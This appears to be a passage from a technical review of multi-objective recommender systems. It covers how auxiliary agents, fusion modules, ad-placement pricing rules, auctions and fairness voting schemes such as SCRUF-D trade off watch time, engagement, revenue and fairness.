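The auxiliary policies also learn from two critics. The main critic estimates watch time, Q₁, and the agent's own critic estimates, say, likes, Qᵢ. If θ stands for the parameters of the auxiliary policy, each update is

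θ ← θ + αg₁ + βgᵢ,

where g₁ and gᵢ are the gradients of Q₁ and Qᵢ with respect to θ. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of θ raises the estimate fastest. The rate α therefore sets how far the likes agent serves watch time, and β how far it serves likes.

When the gradients point in opposite directions, the rates decide which goal prevails. Take a single parameter, such as the weight that the likes agent gives to music videos, with g₁ = −1 and gᵢ = +2. Raising it by a small amount lowers estimated watch time by the same amount and raises estimated likes by twice as much. The update changes the parameter by 2β − α, so to a first approximation

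- estimated watch time changes by −(2β − α) = α − 2β, and
- estimated likes change by 2(2β − α) = 4β − 2α.

Watch time falls once β exceeds α/2. With α and β both at 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.1, watch time falls by 0.1 and likes rise by 0.2. The training rule itself then produces a cross-purpose change. If β is smaller than α/2, watch time rises but the likes agent gets worse at predicting what earns likes, which may make its information less useful.

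Real policies have many parameters, so the first-order change in watch time is α|g₁|² + βg₁·gᵢ, which is negative only if the two gradients oppose each other strongly enough. With many parameters, an engineer could also remove the part of gᵢ that opposes g₁. If g₁ = (−1, 0) and gᵢ = (2, 1), this leaves (0, 1), so the likes agent improves only through the second parameter, which does not affect watch time. Fixed rates α and β instead apply to all of gᵢ, including the part that opposes g₁.

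Attention gives some protection, since the main agent can learn to put less weight on an agent whose information has stopped helping. But standard attention weights add up to one, so they can shift influence from likes to comments but cannot reduce the influence of all auxiliary agents at once. To do that, the main agent would have to learn to discount the combined information in its later layers. The main agent also learns from the main critic's estimates, so if the critic wrongly credits likes with raising watch time, the error will spread to both the attention weights and the α updates.

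### What MMRF gained

On KuaiRand, imitation had an NCIS watch-time score of 10.74. The Pareto method scored 9.79, almost 9% lower, and MMRF scored 11.54, about 7% higher. The Pareto method's loss is similar to the 7.4% loss that Cai and colleagues found.

A second test used data from the platform where MMRF later ran. The table gives watch-time scores for some of the methods compared.

| Method | GAUC | NCIS |
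|---|---|---|
| imitation | 0.6378 | 25.18 |
| Pareto method | 0.6476 | 25.73 |
| TSCAC | 0.6510 | 26.18 |
| MASSA | 0.6466 | 24.26 |
| MMRF without attention | 0.6490 | 24.78 |

The Pareto method did better than imitation on this dataset, although it did worse on KuaiRand. MASSA, which coordinates modules through private signals, had the lowest NCIS score of the five methods. It was designed for modules with separate places on a page, so its poor result in a single feed is weak evidence of how well it works in that setting.

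The last row comes closest to showing harm from auxiliary agents. This version joined the agents' information without attention and scored 1.6% below imitation on watch time, but above imitation on four of the six other responses. A main agent that receives all the agents' information and cannot weight it by situation may favor the secondary measures over watch time. But joining the information also makes the main agent's input larger, which alone can make a network perform worse. The result shows that the way the agents are combined matters, but it does not identify an agent that did harm.

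GAUC and NCIS also rank the models differently. MASSA and MMRF without attention ordered videos by watch time better than imitation did, as measured by GAUC, but both scored lower than imitation on NCIS. This can happen because GAUC gives every pair of videos equal importance. Suppose a user is shown only the top-ranked of four videos, which she would watch for 120, 10, 8 and 6 seconds. A model that swaps only the first two gets five of the six pairs right, but she watches for 10 seconds. A model that correctly ranks the first video at the top but reverses the other three gets only three pairs right, and she watches for 120 seconds.

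In the live test, the engineers divided users into three groups, trained the models for a month, then froze them and compared them for a day. The baseline was again a supervised ranking model.

| Measure | TSCAC | MMRF |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.32% | +0.55% |
| Videos viewed | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| Follows | +0.69% | +1.45% |
| Comments | +0.42% | +1.28% |

MMRF was ahead on all four measures. Watch time rose by almost the same percentage as the number of videos, so users watched more videos and spent about as long on each. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from showing longer videos. Comments rose under TSCAC in this test but fell by 0.619% in its own earlier test. The two tests had different auxiliary goals and baselines, so a platform cannot assume that the same method will affect comments the same way again.

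The result compares MMRF and TSCAC as whole systems, and they differ in more than how they treat interactions. MMRF also trains on videos that the old system never showed, using a separate model to simulate how users would have responded to them. Some of MMRF's 0.23-point lead in watch time may come from these extra examples.

### A warning without a measurement

In their 2026 survey, Ranganathan and colleagues use MMRF as their main example of a hierarchical recommender. They warn that the main agent in such a system is a single point of failure, that the auxiliary agents "may work at cross-purposes, harming the main objective", and that a subordinate agent could drift towards its own secondary measure. They propose that designers borrow from economics, for example from auctions and contract theory, to give agents a reason to cooperate.

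The survey does not measure such harm, in MMRF or elsewhere. The gradient example shows how it can arise, and the version without attention is a multi-agent system that performs worse than imitation, but neither shows that an auxiliary agent lowered watch time in the finished system. The direct test would be to remove one agent, retrain the others and see whether watch time rises. MMRF was never tested with just one auxiliary agent removed, so the agent for likes could increase watch time and the agent for comments reduce it, with the combined effect still positive.

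Ranganathan and colleagues suggest three checks. The first is whether each auxiliary agent is good at its own task, for instance whether the likes agent predicts likes precisely. As with a nominator's own test, a high score there does not measure the agent's effect on the main objective. The second is the attention weights, which show how much the main agent uses an agent's information but not whether that information helps, and the case to worry about is a harmful agent with a large weight. The third, whether the agents' contributions improve watch time, is the right one, but they do not say how to check it.

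### One model to combine the predictions

Many platforms now handle the conflict in a *fusion* module. Prediction models first estimate how likely the user is to like a video, follow its creator or watch for a long time. The fusion module then combines these estimates into one score. According to *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on short-video search, engineers first used automated trial-and-error searches to find good fixed weights, and later used reinforcement learning to choose weights for each user.

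Fixed weights on likes, follows and watch time suit some users badly. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that new users on Kuaishou follow creators at more than twice the rate of the most active users. People tend to show enjoyment of film and television clips by watching for longer, and of music by liking, following or saving. A weight on likes that works for music will therefore undervalue film clips.

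The same engineers repeatedly found that new models ranked videos better for both watch time and interactions in offline tests, but raised watch time and reduced interactions once they went live. One possible explanation is that longer videos leave users time to watch fewer of them. Suppose a user who watches for ten minutes sees twenty 30-second videos and likes each with probability 0.03, for an average of 0.6 likes. A new model shows her 60-second videos that she likes with probability 0.04, and she stays for twelve minutes. Watch time rises by a fifth and she is more likely to like each video, but she sees only twelve videos, so the average falls to 0.48 likes.

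They measure the probability of an interaction per unit of watch time to bring offline and live results closer together. The probability is 0.1% per second for the first set of videos and 0.067% for the second, so the decline is visible before the live test.

The EMER model ranks videos without a formula. It receives all the candidates for a request at once and learns from pairs of videos. In each pair, the video with more positive responses should rank higher, so a video with several ranks above a video with one, which ranks above a video with none. EMER also learns to preserve the order that each prediction model gives. Each of these orders is a separate goal, and its weight is its previous ranking quality divided by its current ranking quality. If the quality for likes falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the weight of likes rises to 1.08, and if the quality for watch time improves from 0.70 to 0.72,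 its weight falls to 0.97.

This serves a similar purpose to TSCAC's constraints, with the advantage that the pressure increases when a response starts to do worse. But it monitors ranking quality, and the engineers report that a better ranking offline can come with fewer interactions live. In Kuaishou's main feeds, EMER raised the time users spent in the app by 1.39%.

*xMTF* (2025) also drops the formula but trains its fusion model by reinforcement learning. On a platform with over 100 million users, it raised daily watch time by 0.833%, well outside the ±0.11% margin that chance could explain. Comments rose by 2.391%, with a margin of ±1.26%, and the changes in likes and follows stayed within their margins, even though no separate agent protected these interactions.

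Fusion modules can still conflict with each other, because a cascade has one at each stage. *UniRec* tested whether giving both stages the same weights would solve this. It took a ranking formula with weights of 1.5 for clicks, 2 for likes and 3 for long views, and searched for the earlier-stage weights that would order videos most similarly across 10,000 requests. The best weights differed from the ranking formula's. The earlier stage sees more candidates and predicts responses less accurately, so the same formula produces a different order there.

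*UniRec* therefore trains two fusion agents together. When two videos reach the later stage, a penalty trains the earlier agent to rank them in the same order as the later agent. Both agents update a shared part of their representation of users and videos. The later agent also receives the earlier agent's internal assessment of each video, but the later agent's gradient does not flow back through that connection. Blocking the gradient limits the kind of interference that MMRF's two rates allow, except in the shared part of the representation.

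Joint training also made a flaw in the reward more damaging. Long videos tend to collect more watch time simply because they are long, so a fusion agent can improve its score by promoting them as a group without getting better at choosing among them. When two stages train together, each can reinforce the other's bias. *UniRec* adds a term that compares videos with others of similar length. In a nine-week test, total watch time rose by 0.675% and the number of active users by 0.189%. The rise in users matters because merely showing longer videos would not obviously cause it. The test also ran far longer than the comparison of TSCAC and MMRF, which covered a single day.

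Even when adjusted for video length, watch time is an incomplete measure of what users value. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) cites evidence that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares all miss. An auxiliary agent trained on any of these three signals would also miss that interest, even if it cooperated well with the main agent.

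## Advertisements and recommendations in one feed

Likes and watch time both come from viewers, but a feed that carries advertisements also has to serve advertisers, who pay for places that posts could have filled. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, an economics paper, puts spending on social media advertising in 2025 at more than 200 billion dollars.

Two systems usually supply a feed that mixes advertisements with recommendations. A recommendation system ranks the *organic* items, which nobody pays to place, by expected engagement or sales. An advertising system ranks the advertisements by expected payment. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) explains that separate teams run the two systems at Taobao, and a third component merges their lists. This kind of component is called a *moderator*.

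Each system's measure omits the other's losses. Advertising revenue does not include the comments a post might have drawn in an advertisement's place, and engagement does not include what an advertiser would have paid for a post's place. Feng and colleagues observed the second kind of loss at Taobao, where clicks on search advertisements fell when product search improved. Many platforms avoided weighing these losses by giving advertisements fixed positions, such as every third place, for all readers.

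### A price for engagement

LinkedIn replaced fixed ad positions with a rule described in *Ads Allocation in Feed via Constrained Optimization* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2020). The ad and recommendation systems each rank their own items, and the rule then merges the two lists to maximise revenue while keeping engagement above a minimum.

A simplified version of the problem shows how the rule arises. For each place k in all the feeds of one day, the moderator can show the next advertisement, which earns rₖ and draws engagement aₖ, or the next post, which draws engagement pₖ. Let xₖ be 1 for the advertisement and 0 for the post, and let E be the minimum. The operator's problem is to

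maximise Σ rₖxₖ subject to Σ [aₖxₖ + pₖ(1 − xₖ)] ≥ E.

Only the constraint links one place to another. A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, removes that link by putting a price on engagement, so that any shortfall costs money and any surplus earns it:

L = Σ rₖxₖ + λ(Σ [aₖxₖ + pₖ(1 − xₖ)] − E).

The terms that contain xₖ add up to xₖ(rₖ + λaₖ − λpₖ). L is therefore largest when the moderator shows the advertisement wherever

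rₖ + λaₖ > λpₖ.

The left side is the advertisement's score and the right side is the post's. Both are amounts of money, so the moderator can rank advertisements and posts in one list and fill each place without looking at the day's other feeds. TSCAC's multipliers, by contrast, weighted the distance from another policy rather than engagement itself.

The operator can find λ by starting at zero and raising it until engagement reaches the minimum, E. At that point, λ is roughly the revenue the operator would gain by lowering the minimum by one unit, so a manager can use it to judge whether the minimum is too strict.

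*Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) had set up LinkedIn's problem the other way round, maximising clicks while keeping revenue above a minimum. The scores have the same form. Dividing them by λ gives aₖ + rₖ/λ for the advertisement and pₖ for the post, which converts each cent of revenue into an equivalent number of clicks. The two versions differ when conditions change. If members lose interest in posts, an operator with an engagement minimum has to give up revenue, while one with a revenue minimum has to accept fewer clicks.

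### Two advertisements and two posts

Suppose a feed has three places and four candidates, with these invented figures:

| Item | Payment (cents) | Engagement | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advertisement for a course | 5 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| advertisement for a bank | 3 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| news of a friend's job | 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| article | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

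At a price of 10 cents per unit of engagement, the moderator leaves out the article, and the page earns 8 cents and draws engagement of 0.62. At 20 cents, the moderator leaves out the bank and moves the friend's news above the course, and the page earns 5 cents and draws engagement of 0.85. If the minimum engagement is 0.80, a price of 10 cents is too low.

The choice between the two pages switches at a λ of about 13 cents, where 3 + 0.02λ = 0.25λ. No price gives a page between the two, but an operator who needs an average of 0.70 can show the bank's ad on 65% of such visits. On a platform with millions of different visits, these jumps largely even out.

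Let G be revenue plus λ times engagement. For any λ, replacing the article with the bank's advertisement raises advertising revenue by 3 cents and lowers engagement by 0.23. This raises G by 0.7 cents when λ = 10 but lowers it by 1.6 cents when λ = 20, so the replacement is a cross-purpose change when λ = 20.

### What the rule gained over fixed positions

Yan and colleagues report benefits in offline simulations and live A/B tests, and LinkedIn adopted the best-performing version for all traffic in its feed as it existed in 2020. LinkedIn has since rebuilt the feed's recommendation system with language models, as reported in PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026).

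Engineers at other companies used LinkedIn's rule as a baseline, which provides an outside measure of its effect. Chen and colleagues replayed about 10 million logged Taobao requests to compare a version of the rule with their own method, HCA2E. The table shows changes relative to fixed positions.

| Target share of advertisements | LinkedIn's rule: revenue | LinkedIn's rule: GMV | HCA2E: revenue | HCA2E: GMV |
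|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +8.57% | +2.47% | +18.04% | +2.78% |
| 10% | +6.58% | +2.21% | +13.42% | +2.78% |
| 12% | +4.62% | +1.82% | +9.61% | +2.10% |

Both methods raised revenue and GMV together, so the fixed positions were not Pareto-optimal. Some of the apparent conflict between the two teams was due to poor placement. The gains shrink as the share of advertisements grows, probably because the moderator then has to fill more places with advertisements less suited to the user.

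HCA2E adds a second price. It treats the day's advertising places as a limited stock and spends them on the visits where they add most. If v is the value that a page gains from its advertisements and n is how many it has, the moderator picks the page with the highest v − ρn, where ρ is the price of one advertising place. If ρ is too low, the feed fills up with advertisements. If it is too high, places go unsold. A controller corrects ρ throughout the day:

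new ρ = old ρ × [1 + γ(m/m\* − 1)],

where m is the recent share of advertisements, m\* the target and γ a step size (not the discount factor of earlier sections). With a target of 8%, an actual share of 10% and γ = 0.1, the price rises by 2.5%.

In live tests in six parts of the Taobao app, HCA2E raised advertising revenue by 3.58% to 11.64% and GMV by 1.01% to 8.65% compared with fixed positions. The engineers tuned the balance between the two goals separately in each part to get positive results, so it is less surprising that both rose everywhere. On the homepage, the average advertisement moved down from position 33 to position 120, so the extra revenue there did not come from pushing advertisements to the top.

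Lu, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking*, tested prices of this kind in a 19-day field experiment with about 329 million impressions. Revenue rose and relevance held steady. They argue that the hand-made scores common in industry give an operator little control over the trade-off, whereas a constraint lets the operator specify what it will not give up.

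### When an advertisement changes its neighbours

The pricing rule scores each item separately. Suppose readers who see the bank's advertisement click less on the one for the course, reducing the course's expected payment from 5 cents to 3.5. At λ = 10, adding the bank's advertisement raised G by 0.7 cents before this effect was counted. After subtracting the lost 1.5 cents, adding it lowers G by 0.8 cents, but the bank's score doesn't include that loss.

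LinkedIn's rule allows for one such effect, the gap between advertisements. In the version that Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cross DQN*, tested at Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services, the score is

(click probability × advertiser's charge + expected sales × commission rate) × exp(β′d),

where d is the distance between two advertisements and β′ sets how much that distance matters. With β′ = 0.1, an advertisement six places after the last one scores about 1.5 times as much as the same advertisement two places after it. Meituan earns commission on organic orders, so much of an organic item's value is already in money. A comment on LinkedIn brings in no commission, and its price has to come from the constraint.

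Distance is only a small part of what neighbours do. Liao and colleagues give a case in which a new advertisement raises the click rates of the organic items around it and lowers that of another advertisement. Cross DQN therefore evaluates whole screens:

1. An action is a string of zeros and ones that marks which places get advertisements. A screen with five places has 2⁵ = 32 possible strings.
2. For each string, the model builds the actual mixed list, keeping the advertisements in their original order and the organic items in theirs.
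3. An attention network compares the items in that list with one another, separately for different combinations of their features. Delivery time and discount are the sort of thing that might matter.
4. A critic estimates the total future reward of each arrangement, and the moderator shows the one with the highest estimate. If the user scrolls on, the process repeats for the next screen.

The reward is advertising revenue plus commission plus η times an experience score, which is 2 for an order, 1 for a click without an order and 0 otherwise. η has the same role here as λ. In the tests, raising η improved the experience score and reduced advertising revenue. A penalty also keeps the average share of advertisements near a target across a large batch of visits, so some users can see many more advertisements than others.

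Liao and colleagues trained the model on 12.7 million requests from March 2021 and used an offline estimator to compare methods at the same share of advertisements.

| Method | Advertising revenue | Commission | Experience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed positions | 0.2211 | 0.2476 | 0.8823 |
| LinkedIn's rule | 0.2372 | 0.2564 | 0.9493 |
| Cross DQN without its arrangement units or penalty | 0.2370 | 0.2722 | 0.9629 |
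| Cross DQN without its penalty | 0.2446 | 0.2737 | 0.9671 |
| Cross DQN | 0.2465 | 0.2742 | 0.9703 |

Cross DQN earned 3.9% more advertising revenue and 6.9% more commission than LinkedIn's rule. The parts that model the arrangement contribute less than the paper's emphasis suggests. They account for about 30% of the total gain in advertising revenue over fixed positions, and only about 6% of the gain in commission. A simpler learned policy, which received the items and the action without building the mixed list, already achieved most of the improvement.

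In the live test, Cross DQN raised advertising revenue by 12.9%, commission by 10.2% and the experience score by 9.1% over a control with fixed advertisement positions, with the share of advertisements held equal. This confirms that learned placement is much better than fixed placement, but does not show whether the arrangement model beats a well-tuned price on real users.

### What changes when advertisers choose their bids

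So far, r has been a known number. In practice, it depends on the advertiser's bid. Unlike a module that recommends phones, which has no private information, an advertiser knows what a customer is worth to it and will report a different figure if that is more profitable.

An auction is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if no advertiser can gain by bidding anything other than its true value, whatever the others bid. One truthful auction is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the value that everyone else loses because it takes part.

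Suppose the payments in the earlier table are bids per showing and λ is 10. Without the bank's advertisement, the article would appear, and it is worth 2.5 cents. The advertisement brings engagement worth 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 cents, so the bank pays 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3 cents, which is also the lowest bid that would have won. Bidding 4 cents would not change the bank's payment, and bidding 2 would lose it a place it values at 3 cents and could have for 2.3. A bank that valued the place at only 1.5 cents could win it by bidding 3, but it would lose 0.8 cents by paying 2.3.

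The advertiser now pays for the externality, including the part that falls on readers. The course pays 1.5 cents by the same calculation, so the platform collects a total of 3.8 cents instead of the 8 cents bid. VCG maximises the total value of the page, not its revenue. An operator who wants to maximise revenue can replace each bid in the ranking with a *virtual value*, a lower figure that accounts for how bids are distributed. This method goes back to the economist Roger Myerson.

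### Rearranging the page after the auction

Many platforms use a simpler design, the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. If three advertisers bid 6, 5 and 1 yuan per click for two places, the first pays 5 and the second pays 1. If the moderator then swaps the two advertisements to please readers but leaves the prices alone, the first advertiser pays 5 yuan per click for the lower place. It would do better to bid 4, since it would then pay 1 yuan per click and might get the higher place. Chen and colleagues warn of such misreporting and note that most methods for merging feeds don't account for it.

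Their remedy is to preserve both the order of the advertisements and the prices from the auction. This also lets the two teams improve their systems independently and leaves the moderator with far fewer pages to compare. But it does not always restore truthfulness, because the auction price takes no account of the article that an advertisement displaces. Suppose the next-highest advertiser has bid 1 cent, so that the auction charges the bank 1 cent, and the moderator then uses the bank's bid to decide whether its advertisement beats the article. A bank that values the place at 1.5 cents would lose to the article if it bid honestly. If it bids 3 cents, it wins the place, pays 1 cent and gains 0.5 cents, even though the order of the advertisements has not changed.

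In *Merging Mechanisms for Ads and Organic Items in E-commerce Platforms*, An, Li and colleagues (2025) state that in a truthful merger, a higher bid must never reduce an item's expected clicks, and a winning advertiser must pay the lowest bid that would have kept its place. They note that on e-commerce platforms the same product can appear as either an advertisement or an organic item. If a lower bid would turn the advertisement into a free recommendation, the advertiser will bid less. A truthful design therefore cannot let an item's bid affect whether it appears in organic form.

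That restriction can prevent the platform from showing the best page. An and colleagues prove that one of their two mechanisms always achieves at least half the value of the best truthful one, where value means revenue plus user experience. With three items and two places, it matches the best truthful mechanism. These are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts of performance on a real site. The model also gives each item a fixed click rate, so it omits the neighbour effects that Cross DQN was built to learn.

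*A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite choice. Its network for Meituan, JEANet, allocates and prices advertisements and organic items together, accounting for how they affect each other. It also handles joint advertisements, in which a shop and a brand share one place and both bid. In tests on synthetic and industrial data, JEANet outperformed the baselines on revenue while preserving user experience. But it is only approximately truthful, so an advertiser may still gain a little by misreporting, and a company that bids millions of times a day has good reason to look for such gains.

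Other work leaves out the auction for now. *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (2025) offers fast ad placement methods that guarantee at least half of the best possible result, and leaves alternative pricing schemes to future work. None of these systems yet combines exact truthfulness, neighbour effects and a live test on a large feed.

### Where the price goes wrong

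The weight λ corrects a conflict only if the engagement estimates it multiplies are right, though some errors do little damage. If the model doubles every estimate, the operator can halve λ and get the same pages as before, provided it sets λ using observed engagement.

Errors that favour one kind of item are worse. Suppose the model estimates the bank advertisement's engagement at 0.12 instead of 0.02. At λ = 20 the advertisement scores 5.4 and displaces the article, which scores 5, and G falls by 1.6 cents. If the operator responds to the drop in engagement by raising λ, the overrated advertisement also gets a larger bonus. At λ = 30 it scores 6.6 and the article scores 7.5, so the article regains its place, but the higher λ may also exclude good advertisements elsewhere. Correcting the engagement estimate is therefore better than raising λ.

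The price also has no effect on places the platform has already promised. LinkedIn lets some advertisers reserve the first advertising place in the feed at a fixed rate, according to Search Engine Land's *LinkedIn opens up top-of-feed Reserved Ads to all managed advertisers*. A reservation gives the advertiser predictable reach, but it gives the moderator less freedom to withhold the advertisement from members who are likely to find it annoying.

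Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Suppose an advertisement earns 3 cents but makes a member worth 50 dollars 0.1 percentage points less likely to stay. The expected loss of 5 cents exceeds the payment, but the member may still click as usual today. Cross DQN's reward stops when the user leaves the feed, and Liao and colleagues leave long-term benefits to future work.

In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the delay directly. They showed randomly chosen groups of members different densities of advertisements while holding the quality of the advertisements constant. Over the first three months, the long-term effect was much smaller than the short-term one. On that evidence, a λ based on a brief test would penalize advertisements too heavily, whereas the usual concern is that it would penalize them too lightly. The evidence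 is thin, though, because Yan withdrew the paper a few months later, commenting that it needed more polish, and three months is a short time in which to see people give up a professional network. Members also adapted differently depending on how active they had been, so a single λ for the whole feed would probably be too high for some of them and too low for others.

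## Agents for users, providers and society that vote or negotiate

Advertisers pay for places in a feed, so an auction can price what they want, but borrowers in poor countries, film-makers and residents of crowded cities make no bids. Some researchers therefore give each of these groups its own agent and combine the agents' preferences by voting or through repeated proposals. The agents are meant to disagree, since an agent for neglected borrowers would be useless if it ranked loans exactly as the lender does. The designer has to decide how much influence each agent gets, and may have no main objective to check the result against.

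### Fairness agents on a lending site

Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) describe one such system, SCRUF-D, in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*. *Social choice* is the study of how to turn several parties' preferences into one decision, for example by voting. Their main case is Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in the developing world.

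Interviews with Kiva's stakeholders produced several ideas of fairness. One is to show more loans from countries whose borrowers rarely get funded. Another is to promote loans above $5,000, which often go to productive cooperatives but attract fewer lenders because each contribution makes less difference. A third is to match risky loans with lenders who accept risk. Each idea needs its own way of measuring success, so SCRUF-D gives each one a *fairness agent* with three parts:

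- a measure, mᵢ, which looks at recent recommendations and returns a number from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (the target is met);
- a compatibility test, cᵢ, which returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the current user suits the agent's items;
- a preference over items, such as a score of 1 for every health loan and 0 for every other loan.

The ordinary recommender, which ranks items by the user's predicted interest, counts as one more agent and always takes part.

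When a user arrives, an *allocation rule* decides which fairness agents act. Aird and colleagues test three. "Least Fair" picks the agent with the lowest mᵢ and ignores the user's tastes. "Weighted" lets every agent act, with a weight proportional to (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ. "Lottery" draws one agent at random, using those weights as probabilities. Suppose an agent for neglected countries has m = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and an agent for large loans has m = 0.75 and c = 0.4. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which normalize to weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

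A *voting rule* then merges the preferences of the active agents with the recommender's ranking. In the paper's example, the recommender has a weight of 0.75 and an agent for health loans has a weight of 0.25. The recommender predicts a rating of 0.6 for a clothing loan and 0.3 for a health loan. The combined scores are 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for the clothing loan and 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.475 for the health loan, so the health loan ranks first.

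For the next user, the lottery draws an agent for African loans. A loan with a predicted rating of 0 now scores 0.25 and takes the last of three places from a loan with a predicted rating of 0.3, which scores 0.225. By the time a third user arrives, every agent has met its target, and that user gets the recommender's list unchanged.

### Two voting rules, two lists

The method in this illustration, called Rescore, adds up weighted scores. The other three rules in the tests use only the order of the items:

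- *Borda* gives each item points for its place in each ranking and adds the points up.
- *Copeland* compares every pair of items and gives a point to the one that the weighted majority prefers. The item with the most points comes first.
- *Ranked Pairs* makes the same comparisons but fixes the most decisive results first, and skips any result that would contradict those already fixed.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The recommender ranks four loans in the order shop, farm, school, clinic, and the page has room for three. The only active fairness agent prefers the clinic and is indifferent among the others. Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place, and tied loans split the points for their places equally.

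| Recommender's weight | List under Borda | List under Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | shop, farm, school | shop, farm, school |
| 0.60 | shop, farm, clinic | shop, farm, school |
| 0.45 | shop, clinic, farm | clinic, shop, farm |
| 0.30 | clinic, shop, farm | clinic, shop, farm |

At a weight of 0.60, for instance, the clinic gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 Borda points. The school gets 0.6 × 1 from the recommender and 0.4 × 1 from the fairness agent, or 1.0 in total, so the clinic replaces it. As the recommender's weight falls, Borda moves the clinic up one place at a time, while Copeland puts it last at any weight above 0.5 and first at any weight below. Aird and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests. With one active fairness agent, Copeland and Ranked Pairs gave the same result at every recommender weight they tried below 1.

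Adding a second fairness agent can make Copeland even less responsive. Suppose the recommender has a weight of 0.45, the clinic's agent has 0.275, and an agent that prefers the farm has 0.275. The two fairness agents together outweigh the recommender, but the farm's agent is indifferent between the shop and the clinic, and the clinic's agent is indifferent between the shop and the farm. The shop therefore beats each of them by 0.45 to 0.275, and the list stays as the recommender ranked it.

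The three rules based on order ignore how far apart the predicted ratings are. If the predicted ratings of the school and the clinic were 0.41 and 0.40, swapping them would make almost no difference to the lender. If they were 0.80 and 0.10, it would make a large difference. Rescore would treat the two cases differently, while Borda and Copeland would treat them the same way.

### What the rules cost in accuracy

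Aird and colleagues tested the rules on MovieLens, a public dataset with about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. One agent promoted films with female writers or directors, with a target of 12% of recommendations. The other promoted films with non-English scripts, with a target of 28%. Each target matches that group's share of the catalogue.

In the table, accuracy is nDCG, discounted cumulative gain rescaled so that a perfect ranking scores 1. The fairness figures are the share of such films in the recommendations divided by the target. For each combination, the researchers chose the recommender's weight that gave the most fairness with an accuracy loss of at most 5%. Copeland with the lottery exceeded that limit at every weight, as did OFair, an earlier method that treats fairness as a kind of diversity.

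| Method | Accuracy | Non-English films | Films by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommender alone | 0.0331 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Rescore, lottery | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| Rescore, weighted | 0.0318 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| Borda, weighted | 0.0318 | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| Ranked Pairs, weighted | 0.0316 | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Copeland, lottery | 0.0297 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| OFair | 0.0261 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Rescore with the lottery more than doubled the share of non-English films and nearly tripled the share of films by women, while reducing accuracy by 1.2%. Most of the unfairness in the original lists could therefore be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Aird and colleagues also found settings where a small amount of reranking improved both accuracy and fairness. Further gains in fairness reduced accuracy more. Ranked Pairs with weighted agents raised films by women from 0.31 to 0.39 of their target but left accuracy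 4.5% below the recommender's.

No voting rule brought films by women to even 40% of their target, although non-English films passed theirs. One likely reason is that the agents had too few films by women to choose from. In a companion study, *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023), the agents could reorder only items that the recommender had already returned. Like a ranker, a voting rule cannot add a film that is missing from the candidates.

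On data from 4,005 Kiva lenders, fairness did not reduce accuracy. The recommender alone scored 0.0074 for accuracy, while every voting combination scored between 0.0080 and 0.0090, and almost all of them met both fairness targets. But the recommender in this test was a simple one, known to favour popular items. Multi-FR, a method that optimises accuracy and fairness for all users in one batch, reached an accuracy of 0.0262, although its fairness was much lower. The Kiva result therefore suggests that an operator with a weak recommender can add fairness without losing accuracy, but it is little evidence of how much accuracy a strong recommender would lose.

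The companion study compared the rules on a different version of the Kiva test and on artificial data. Rescore generally kept more accuracy, Copeland gained more fairness, and Borda fell in between. When all the fairness agents acted at once, the recommender usually outvoted them under Copeland and Ranked Pairs, as in the example with two fairness agents. Aird and colleagues call these results very preliminary.

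### Who arrives, and who pays

SCRUF-D responds to what users have recently seen. A method that plans fair lists for all users in advance can fail if the users with the fairest lists don't visit. To test this, Aird and colleagues simulated three groups of 500 users. The first group suited one fairness agent, the next suited the other, and the last suited neither strongly. The researchers added up each agent's shortfall, 1 − mᵢ, over the whole run.

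All three allocation rules cut this total at least tenfold. The lottery and weighted rules did so partly by promoting an agent's items less when few suitable users were arriving. Least Fair had the smallest shortfalls but the lowest accuracy, because it promoted items to users regardless of their tastes. In the companion study, Least Fair kept choosing an agent whose target was hard to reach, which left the other agent with few chances to act.

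Choosing suitable users for fairness adjustments reduces the total loss of personalisation but concentrates it on those users. The compatibility test tends to select users with varied histories, on the assumption that they will accept more kinds of item. A lender who has funded only farms in one country keeps a fully personalised list, while a lender with broad interests gets most of the fairness adjustments. Aird and colleagues use the social-choice term "bossy" for users with such narrow tastes, and suggest that an operator may want a minimum contribution to fairness from every user.

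### Who sets the weights in SCRUF-D

The operator sets the recommender's weight, which limits how much the fairness agents can reduce accuracy. The allocation rule then divides the remaining influence among the agents, and this division depends on the target set for each one. Suppose 10% of recent recommendations were large loans. With a target of 20%, m is 0.5 and the agent's need, 1 − m, is 0.5. With a target of 40%, m is 0.25 and the need is 0.75. Doubling the target raises the agent's claim on the next user by half, even though the share of large loans is still 10%.

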